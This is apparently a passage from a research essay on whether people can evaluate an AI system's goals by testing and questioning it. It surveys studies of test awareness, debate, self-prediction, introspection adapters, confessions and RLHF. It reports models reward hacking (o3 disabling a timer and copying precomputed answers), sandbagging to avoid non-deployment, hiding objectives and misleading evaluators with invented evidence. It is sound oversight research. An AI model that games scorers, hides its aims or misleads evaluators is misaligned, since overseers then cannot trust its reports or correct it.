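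Someone evaluating a stated goal could do the same with different readings of a sentence. A system that wants the kitchen spotless by six may or may not want to keep the food. The two readings lead to different behaviour only when there is food in the fridge, so that is the case to examine. A language model could propose the readings, as it proposes the candidates in PICK, but if none of them would lead the system to throw out the food, the search won't identify the full fridge as a case to examine.

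No experiment has yet varied only whether people find the case themselves or are shown it. Researchers could do this with Hurley's rules by having some people draw their own paths and showing others paths computed by software, including a losing one wherever it exists. Those who saw a losing path would almost certainly recognise it, since the game defines losing exactly. A more useful version would give participants an aim that nobody has fully written down, because evaluators have to judge against such aims.

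PICK also depends on cases that people can take in at a glance. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries partly for this reason. To judge whether a query has returned the right result, a person may have to compare it with the underlying tables, and participants in an earlier study by other researchers found this difficult even with small databases. If an AI wants to reorganise a hospital's staffing, the outcome would be hard to take in, like a large database result. Somebody would have to reduce it to a few facts before an evaluator could judge it, and that person could leave out the fact that matters.

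### What an evaluator can test

The claim in premise 3 that an evaluator can't run tests is too strong. Anyone with access to the system can put it in a simulated situation and watch what it does. If a system's goal is a spotless kitchen, the evaluator can put it in a simulated kitchen with a full fridge and see what happens to the food, without needing the system's code or a list of its options.

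But some situations, including the ones that matter most, are too dangerous to rehearse. Nobody can give a system control of a power grid just to see what it would do. A simulated grid is safer, but its builders may leave out a harm they didn't think of. Testers also have to keep the system from acting outside the simulation. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested.

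Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, propose judging imagined outcomes instead. Language models first list a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. Software then combines values of these features into pairs of outcomes. One choice might be between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. The software uses many such choices to work out how much weight each feature should have in a reward function.

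The researchers tried this method on pandemic rules, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. In one insulin task, a language model wrote rewards directly from a realistic description of the aims. These rewards ranked outcomes much as chance would, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.27 against the true objective and wide variation between runs. When a language model used the same description to choose between imagined outcomes, the resulting reward reached 0.85. The method didn't do best in every comparison, and on one traffic task it did worse than writing the reward directly.

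The choices in these experiments came from a language model or from the true objective, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. The method also depends on the list of features. If nobody lists the force on a patient's arm, no imagined outcome will include it.

Another difficulty is that AI systems can notice when they are being tested. The boat in CoastRunners couldn't adjust its behavior for a test, but current language models might. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal activity that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple detector reading this activity would pick out the test more than 70 percent of the time. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that detects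 a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Evidence on how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in its model Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, but the effects on other tests were limited, according to a company report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). This doesn't prove that the model had been behaving well for show, because wondering whether a request is a test may also help it spot misuse in ordinary conversations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave test awareness as a reason why it couldn't properly assess the same model's alignment, according to a thread on Ivanov's page at the online forum LessWrong. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting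 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

Assuming the system is honest removes part of this problem, because an honest system wouldn't try to mislead people by behaving well in a test to win their trust. But an honest system could still act differently in a test without meaning to deceive anyone. It might follow the test's rules more strictly than it would follow instructions at work, because it takes the rules to be the point of the exercise. Or it might press harder on a patient's arm because it knows the patient is simulated. The evaluator would be wrong to treat this harmful behaviour as proof of a dangerous goal, because it might never occur with a real patient.

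## What questioning an honest system can reveal

An evaluator who can't safely test a system in a situation can still ask it what it would do there. This is the evaluator's one advantage over reward designers, who can't question a reward function, and how much it helps depends on what the evaluator asks.

### Three questions about one goal

Suppose an honest system has learned to want exactly what participant P23 rewarded in Hungry Thirsty. It describes its goal as "I like being fed and watered best, and I quite like being either." The evaluator wants it to eat as much as possible, and doesn't know that it would stay at the water if the food were far away. The evaluator might ask any of these questions:

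- A scenario question: "What would you do in situation X?"
- An objection question: "Which consequence of your goal would I object to most?"
- A gap question: "What have I not asked that matters?"

The scenario question exposes the flaw if X is a grid with the food in the far corner. The system would answer, "I'd stay at the water and keep drinking." But if the evaluator asks about food in the next corner, the system would answer, "I'd eat until I got thirsty, go back for a drink and return to the food," which is true and reassuring. The scenario question therefore works only if the evaluator has the foresight to ask about distant food. It does save the evaluator from calculating what the agent would do there, so it would help someone who thought of the far corner but miscalculated.

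The objection question has the system do the searching. The evaluator doesn't need to think about distance, because the system can go through the layouts, find the result the evaluator would like least, and report, "If the food is far from the water, I'll never eat." To do this, the system has to know that the evaluator cares about eating. If it thought the evaluator was worried about its comfort, it might instead reply, "On the walk back to the water, I'll be hungry and thirsty at the same time," which would be honest but wouldn't reveal the flaw.

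A system might answer the gap question with "You haven't asked how far the food is from the water." This gives the evaluator an X for a scenario question, though it doesn't describe anything bad. Such an answer is also easier for the system to give, because it can report the facts that would change its behaviour most even if it has a poor idea of what the evaluator wants. There are few such facts in Hungry Thirsty, but almost any fact might change what a system with internet access does, so that system would again have to guess which ones the evaluator cares about.

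### When questioning beats the designers

Suppose an evaluator reads a flawed goal and sees nothing wrong with it. Questioning will expose the flaw if the evaluator asks a question whose true answer would reveal it (probability q), the system answers accurately and completely (a), and the evaluator recognises that what the answer describes is bad (r). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance that all three succeed is q × a × r.

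If reading alone has a miss rate of m, questioning lowers it to

m(1 - qar).

Let D be the miss rate of reward designers. The evaluator does better than the designers when m(1 - qar) is less than D, or equivalently when

qar > 1 - D/m.

With illustrative values of D = 0.53 and m = 0.8, qar has to exceed about 0.34. The 0.53 is the share of flawed submissions in the study by Booth and colleagues, not a miss rate, and the 0.8 is a guess that people who only read a goal do considerably worse than that.

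| q | a | r | qar | Miss rate after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

In the top row, the evaluator misses about half as many flaws as the designers. In the bottom row, the system is just as accurate and the evaluator just as good at recognising bad outcomes, but the evaluator seldom asks the right question and so misses more flaws than the designers. The threshold also depends on D. If designers miss only 30 percent of flaws, qar has to exceed 0.625, which the top row barely does.

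The q in this formula applies only to flawed goals that the evaluator has already read and approved, and it is probably lowest for those because people ask about what worries them. An evaluator would ask many questions about "I want to control the power grid" but hardly any about "I want to move forward as far as I can."

Suppose an evaluator would ask the revealing question about 90 percent of the flawed goals that sounded bad, but only 30 percent of those that sounded fine. With m = 0.8, the formula should use 0.3, because the evaluator has already caught the goals that sounded bad. This gives a miss rate of 0.61. Using the average over all flawed goals, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, would wrongly make the evaluator look as good as the designers. Researchers would overestimate the value of questioning in the same way if they measured how often people ask good questions about flawed goals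 in general.

One remedy is to ask the objection question about every goal, however harmless it sounds. Then q is 1, and success depends much more on a, because the system has to find the bad consequence and predict that the evaluator would object to it. That is harder than describing what it would do in a given situation, so a should be lower. But a could be much lower before the evaluator did worse than the designers. With r = 0.9 and the same D and m, the evaluator does better if the system names the flaw more than 37.5 percent of the time.

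### Showing people the plan

A well-known exchange from 2012 was largely about r, the chance that a person who sees what an AI intends will recognise a bad plan. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky assessed Yudkowsky's research organisation for GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He complained that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool.

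Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets a user who doesn't like it change the settings to get another. He said a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely intermediate outcomes and some other high-scoring options, and leaves the decision to a person. He saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its user, since it is programmed only to display results.

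Karnofsky was much less hopeful about judging a goal in advance. He imagined a team that designed a goal for a vastly superhuman AI, believed it had an airtight argument that the goal was safe, and asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check it. If the team then let the AI reshape the world, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. In terms of the formula, he thought m was close to 1 even for experts, but that people who saw a plan and its consequences would do far better.

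Yudkowsky replied that people may not understand what a tool shows them. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI presented a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, nobody could confirm from the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted, so the user would have to take the answer on faith. Yudkowsky also rejected the 90 percent figure, arguing that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something.

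Yudkowsky expected new problems if the designers asked for plans that people could understand. Someone would then have to specify what the software should optimise when it explains a plan. If it selects explanations that lead to results people would call good, it may produce false explanations that bring those results about. If it optimises only for accurate predictions, it may select a prediction that comes true because people hear it. He thought that writing even the simple-sounding instruction "Just make suggestions" as a program would raise many of the same difficulties as building a safe agent.

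The assumption that the system is honest removes the worry about useful falsehoods and weakens the protein example. An evaluator can learn what the system expects to happen, and whether it wants that, without confirming that the protein will fold correctly. They can easily judge "This will cure the patients and leave them infertile" even when the sequence is hard to judge. But somebody or something has to turn the sequence into that sentence and decide which effects to include. Google Maps displays journey times because its makers knew that drivers care about them. If nobody had thought of infertility, a clear and accurate description of the protein's effects could still omit it. Karnofsky's proposal therefore works best where people already know which outcomes to look for.

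### Checking an answer you couldn't work out

Someone who can't follow a calculation can sometimes still check its result. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind man that his two socks are different colours, but he can't see any difference. He shows the friend one sock in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend will always know if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So 20 correct answers in a row would give the man excellent evidence that the colours differ.

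In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a much weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it. In 1990, the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with little computing time can use such questioning to check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if settling it would take the computer an enormous amount of time. A verifier who only reads a written proof can check only claims that have reasonably short proofs. Most computer scientists believe this is a far smaller set of claims, though nobody has proved it.

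*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to a person questioning a language model. Its example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The organiser then draws requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it only after enough have passed. The guarantee against accepting a bad schedule holds whatever the model answers, so it covers honest mistakes as well as lies.

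How much random checking helps depends on how many of the possible checks would reveal an error. If a schedule breaks one requirement out of 100, a random check finds the conflict one time in 100. The organiser would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5 percent, which is more work than checking every requirement once. By contrast, a random test for matrix multiplication catches any wrong result at least half the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong result after five runs is at most about 3 percent. Interactive proofs are powerful because they rewrite claims so that a single error affects a large share of the possible questions.

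People also make mistakes when they check things, which the classical theory ignores. Zhang and colleagues show that a true claim's guaranteed chance of acceptance is found by multiplying, across all the checks, the chance that the model answers adequately by the chance that the person checks correctly. If both are 95 percent, the guarantee after ten checks is only about 36 percent. Extra questions therefore protect against bad claims but also cause more good ones to be rejected. That's probably worthwhile for a dangerous goal, but a person who rejects most safe goals will soon lose the job.

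The theory of interactive proofs covers only statements that are definitely true or false. "This schedule has no conflicts" qualifies because the organiser can list everything that would count as a conflict. For "this goal is safe" to qualify, the evaluator would have to list everything they would object to, and an evaluator who could do that would have much less need to ask questions. A claim about a specific situation, such as "If the food is nine steps away, I will never leave the water", is precise enough to check. Interactive proofs could therefore help an evaluator catch a mistaken answer about a situation, but they don't help anyone think of the situation to ask about.

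### People who question advisers

There is more evidence on whether people can get the truth out of an adviser by questioning it. Many of the experiments compare consultancy with debate. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned to it, which is wrong about half the time. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds with GPT-4o advisers, which had relevant sources and which they could question. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, which had two advisers, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies, which had one.

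That makes questioning a single adviser look useless, but the average combines consultants who argued for the truth with consultants who argued against it.

| Consultant argued for | Judge's first verdict | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The truth | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| A falsehood | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| A falsehood | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

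Across the combined rows, accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the consultant argued for the truth, a larger gain than debate produced. It fell from 61 to 37 percent when the consultant argued for a falsehood. An honest system that is also right resembles the consultants who argued for the truth. The resemblance is imperfect because those consultants were trying to win an argument, and the judges had to decide for themselves whether to believe them.

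The third row also shows that questioning can do harm, which the miss-rate formula leaves out. About half the judges who were right at first changed their minds when the consultant argued for a falsehood. If a sincere but mistaken system talked an evaluator out of a correct worry with probability t, the miss rate would rise by (1 - m)t. With m = 0.8 and t = 0.5, it would go from 0.28 to 0.38. Evaluators who spot a problem when they read a goal should therefore be slow to drop their concern just because the system reassures them.

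In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a larger and more recent set of experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 served as advisers. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group's improvement was large, but it started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and its final accuracy was still poor, at less than eight points above that level.

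Debate could help someone evaluate a goal mainly by raising q. An opponent trying to show that the goal is dangerous has a reason to bring up distant food, even if the evaluator never would. Similarly, in earlier work by Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite in their paper on interactive proofs, criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But Carro and colleagues' debaters argued over two answers the researchers had written in advance, so nobody had to discover what the argument should be about.

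Using several evaluators may help too. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave confident people more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Evaluators could also pool their questions. If three people each had an independent 30 percent chance of asking the right question, at least one would ask it 66 percent of the time. Their chances wouldn't be independent, though, because people who fill gaps in a sentence the same way tend to miss the same questions.

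Weaker AI systems don't seem to be a safe substitute for human judges. In the same experiments, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit across the models they tested.

In both of these studies, the researchers decided what the argument would be about. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people ask good questions. In one of its studies, 192 people talked freely with a 2023 version of GPT-4 about difficult questions, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. An evaluator could similarly ask a system for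 the best case against its goal before discussing that goal with it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both unaided people and the model alone. The original researchers had partly credited this result to participants' cross-examination of the model. But in the reanalysis, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. People probably talk for longer when a question is hard, so this doesn't show that follow-up questions do harm. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the participants' success came from a simpler strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model.

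People can reasonably rely on an honest, well-informed system to tell them what it would do, but not whether its goal is acceptable. Someone who trusts the system also has no reason to ask about the far corner. None of these experiments measured how often people ask the question that matters, so there is no good estimate of q.

The evidence on more capable systems is also indirect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that every oversight method they tested succeeded less often as the AI system being overseen grew stronger. They tested these methods in games such as Mafia, where the stronger player wins by fooling the weaker one. An honest system wouldn't try to fool anyone, but its plans could still become harder to understand, and then r would fall.

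### Explanations and outcomes

An evaluator may not be able to tell whether an explanation has helped by judging its quality. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI explanations could teach people a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to ruling out half of the remaining suspect parts. A program learned this strategy from examples, and language models explained it in plain English.

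Three language models scored the explanations for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth, and rated them above the handwritten templates that researchers had used to explain programs in two earlier projects. People then checked the top-scoring explanations for errors and chose which to use in teaching.

Of the 144 people in the final analysis, 40 practised without explanations, 62 practised with the AI explanations, and 42 practised with short explanations written by an expert. Everyone then chose tests for 15 problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem.

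Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the expert's short explanations did better on circuits than those who read the AI's explanations or none. Ai and colleagues found this by splitting the participants into subgroups after the main tests had come out negative, so the result needs repeating. They suspect that the AI explanations contained more than people could take in, and that the AI judges didn't penalise this enough. The learners never rated the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that people mistake a thorough explanation for a useful one.

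Participants couldn't ask questions either, and they had to learn a method well enough to apply it to new problems, which is harder than judging a bad outcome after hearing about it. An evaluator would need that kind of understanding to predict, from an account of P23's reward, what the agent would do in a layout nobody had mentioned. But a person can object to "I'll never eat" without knowing how rewards add up, so it makes sense to ask a system what will happen before asking why.

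## How reliable AI systems' answers about themselves are

A person can object to "I'll never eat" only if the system knows that it will never eat and says so. The previous section's formula used *a* for the chance that a system answers accurately and completely. Honesty alone doesn't make that chance high, because a system that says only what it believes can still give an evaluator an inaccurate or incomplete answer in three ways.

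An AI system may not know its own goal, and so may sincerely report the wrong one. The agent that followed its partner between coloured spheres might have done this if it could talk.

An AI system may know its goal but mispredict its behaviour in a new situation. For example, an agent that had learned P23's reward could list its four preferences correctly but wrongly predict that it would walk to food nine steps away, because it had never added up the rewards.

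An AI system may also predict its behaviour correctly but leave out the part that matters. A system whose goal is a spotless kitchen may predict that it will throw out the food, but not mention this because it lacks the information that anybody wants the food.

More questions can bring out an omission, but no question will get a goal out of a system that doesn't know it.

### Predicting their own behaviour

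In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models how often they would do certain things and compared the answers with what the models did. They tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tests and breaking company policy.

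In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a user pushes back after the model has answered an exam question correctly. The researchers measured how often each model gave in on each exam subject and asked it to predict those rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in.

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
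|---|---|
| The model reads a description of the situation and predicts its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| It reads the same description and predicts what capable AI agents in general would do | 0.16 |
| The model sees its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model sees the same record | 0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions and predicts its own behaviour | 0.24 |
| It sees the same questions and predicts what AI agents in general would do | 0.28 |
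| Other models see the same questions and predict their own behaviour | 0.35 |
| Average of how other models behaved | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that models' answers about themselves are more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. When models were given the exact questions, their answers about themselves fitted their own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25.

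Correlations for plain self-reports were between -0.11 and 0.08 on the evaluations of discriminatory decisions and policy breaking, even though models differed a great deal in both behaviors. Models differed much less in cheating on tests, where only about a tenth of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so each model had little to know about itself that wasn't also true of the others.

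On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Some of this bias might disappear in an honest system. In a test of misuse under pressure, models flatly denied that they would misbehave, but their answers about AI agents in general were somewhat informative. They seem to have had relevant knowledge that they didn't apply, or didn't admit to applying, when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

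Even without the flattery, an AI system's answers about itself mostly reflect how AI assistants usually behave. They could help an evaluator who is worried about a common failing, but not about a goal peculiar to that system. If P23's agent answered from general knowledge of AI agents, it would predict that it would go and find the food, since most agents that need food would.

However, the experiment may understate how well models can predict their own behavior, because it required a model to estimate how often it would do something over many attempts. An evaluator often wants to know which plan a system would choose in one situation, and the system might find that out by working through the situation as if it were real. In earlier work closer to this case, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses to single prompts, and took the results as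 evidence that models have some privileged access to facts about themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models and found that it changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30 percent of the time, and researchers train it to say so. If the training also lowers that rate to 20 percent, the model's answer describes how it behaved before the training. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts, but not about how often a model would do something across many situations. Larger models did no better at plain self-report, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

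### Reporting what training has instilled

Testing whether a system knows its own goal is harder, because researchers need to know the right answer. They usually solve this by training a particular behaviour into a model and then checking whether the model can describe it.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that makes a model describe what it has learned. It detected all seven behaviours they had planted, including cases where a model had become broadly misaligned in a way that wasn't predictable from its training data alone. But the method requires the dataset used in training, which an outside evaluator may not have.

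The closest earlier method missed some of the seven behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks, and then trained a single adapter across the copies so that each one described its own behaviour. They hoped the adapter would also work on models whose behaviour it had not been trained to describe.

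The adapter had some success when Shenoy and colleagues tested it on 56 models that other researchers had given concerning behaviours and trained not to confess. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour in 59 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success. The adapter also raised many false alarms. When the researchers attached it to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's training data and weren't present in the model.

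One of the test models comes closer to having a goal. Its makers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, the software that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions and checked whether its answers admitted to any of 52 such behaviours. It admitted to 2 without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that it had picked up without direct training. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, the aim that all the behaviours served.

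An evaluator who heard about the 16 behaviours would have had to guess the aim, and might have guessed correctly. It isn't clear whether the model didn't know its aim or was still concealing it. The adapter may also have been poor at summarising many behaviours, because it had learned from copies with only one each.

Models seem to contain more information about themselves than they ordinarily report. An adapter with very few adjustable numbers, attached to one layer of a model, did 69 percent as well as the full version, which is hard to explain unless most of the information was already in the model. With an adapter, the largest of three models in one family described its planted behaviours 77 percent of the time, and the smallest 38 percent. Without one, all three stayed below 10 percent. Greater size seems to have given the models more information to report without leading them to report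 it unaided.

Models can sometimes describe their own behavior without being trained to do so. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write insecure code could state that its code was insecure. Shenoy and colleagues call this ability unreliable. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that it relies on separate internal features for different subjects. If so, a model that accurately reports one problem in its behavior may still be unable to report another.

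### Willingness to report an objective

Some impressive results on hidden objectives show that a model is willing to reveal them, which the argument already assumes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective. In one, it had to book flights for visitors, with secret instructions to use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

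The ordinary model always denied having a secret objective, while the retrained model nearly always admitted it, despite instructions to keep it confidential. The retrained model's detection score was 0.98, where 1 means catching every hidden objective with no false alarms. When questioned further, it gave between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

But the secret objective was in the model's instructions, so the model could read it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to pursue an objective in training without being able to describe it, and that their results might not apply to such objectives.

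The training worked because it taught the model to report its beliefs. In one variant, the researchers used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to admit errors it didn't believe it had made removed most of the effect on hidden objectives, while training it to stand by answers it believed restored most of the effect, even though those answers were false. This fits the distinction between honesty and truthfulness that the argument relies on. It also means a model with a mistaken belief about its goal would learn to report that belief.

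The type of question also mattered. Direct questions about hidden objectives worked best, and questions about harm worked worst, partly because some objectives, such as booking expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. The objection question may have the same weakness, because a system that doesn't regard wasting money as harm can honestly answer that it has done no harm.

### Admitting what they have done

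It is easier for a system to report that it exploited a loophole than to predict whether it would, because it can look back at its own actions. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It instead wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing mechanism so that the program appeared to take almost no time.

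METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which had no information about its designers' intentions, o3 could exploit a scorer and recognise that its user would object. On some other tasks, though, o3 consistently judged that its exploits matched the user's intentions.

This is good news for evaluators, with two qualifications. METR asked o3 about a plan that its researchers had already noticed, so o3 didn't have to decide whether the exploit was worth mentioning. Models can also condemn this kind of cheating, claim they would never do it, and then do it anyway, so an evaluator who asked such a model only in advance would be falsely reassured.

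OpenAI has since trained a model to make such admissions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user as usual. It then receives a second message requesting a confession, in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

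On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The total includes cases in which the model behaved well, so this is not the share of violations it left unconfessed. If it had misbehaved in a hypothetical 20 percent of cases, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the same work, gives a better idea of how often the model confessed. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, it confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. In five tests for made-up facts, it made something up and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and neither made anything up nor confessed in 42.2 percent. Even if it made something up without admitting it in all the remaining 18.6 percent, it would have admitted about 68 percent of its inventions.

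According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. An evaluator should therefore expect such failures even from a system that is trying to tell the truth.

In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer case of omission. They report that further training generally made the model more likely to admit misbehaving, but that it appeared to do worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

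This case resembles that of the model that revealed 16 of its habits but not the aim behind them. Both models reported what they did more readily than why they did it, and the why is what an evaluator of goals most needs to know. However, two cases are very few, and Barak and colleagues describe theirs as borderline. They also warn that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about, but not to things they didn't know to ask about.

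### When approval becomes the objective

If a company uses people's approval of the answers to train or select systems, and not just to assess them, the evaluator's judgement becomes a reward function. What reward designers have learned about loopholes then applies to it. In this case, a system with a dangerous goal can be rewarded because evaluators like its description of that goal.

An evaluator can approve dangerous systems even when they state their goals honestly. Suppose a company has 100 honest systems with dangerous goals, and an evaluator would recognise the danger in 80 of them. If the company keeps only the systems whose goals the evaluator approves, 20 dangerous ones remain. Having the same evaluator check again won't help, because that evaluator can't see what is wrong with them. Steiner's open and honest Midas-like system would be one of the 20.

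Training on approval can be worse, because it changes the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common way to train a model to give answers that people rate highly. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

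The researchers trained one version of the reading model on a reward that imitated people's judgements of this task and another on a reward learned from general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The table shows the miss rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

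| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were barely more often correct. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented evidence that people found convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so they hadn't become lazier. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less.

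The models in this study were small, and the evaluators had very little time. The evaluators were also judging programs and answers to reading questions, and a claim like "I would not throw out the food" might be easier or harder to fake. The result is still directly relevant because nobody asked the models to mislead anyone. The reward had the same flaws as the human judgments it imitated, and the models learned to exploit them.

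More recent evidence comes mostly from other kinds of experiment. Redwood Research reports, based on one researcher's experience rather than measurement, that current systems often seem to try to make sloppy work look good, mainly on larger and harder tasks. It has also published work suggesting that models including GPT-5.6 Sol exploit scorers because doing so raises their score. Such a system would have a reason to try to raise an evaluator's rating too.

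In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a model learning to write code lost reward when a measure based on its self-reports indicated cheating. Cheating stayed rare, at 0.8 percent late in training, so there is no sign that the model learned to hide it. But the measure increasingly flagged honest work. Honest solutions that passed scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.01 under a detector that learned from the model's behaviour. The self-reports became less reliable once they affected the reward, though the errors were false alarms rather than missed cheating.

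### Rewarding accuracy separately

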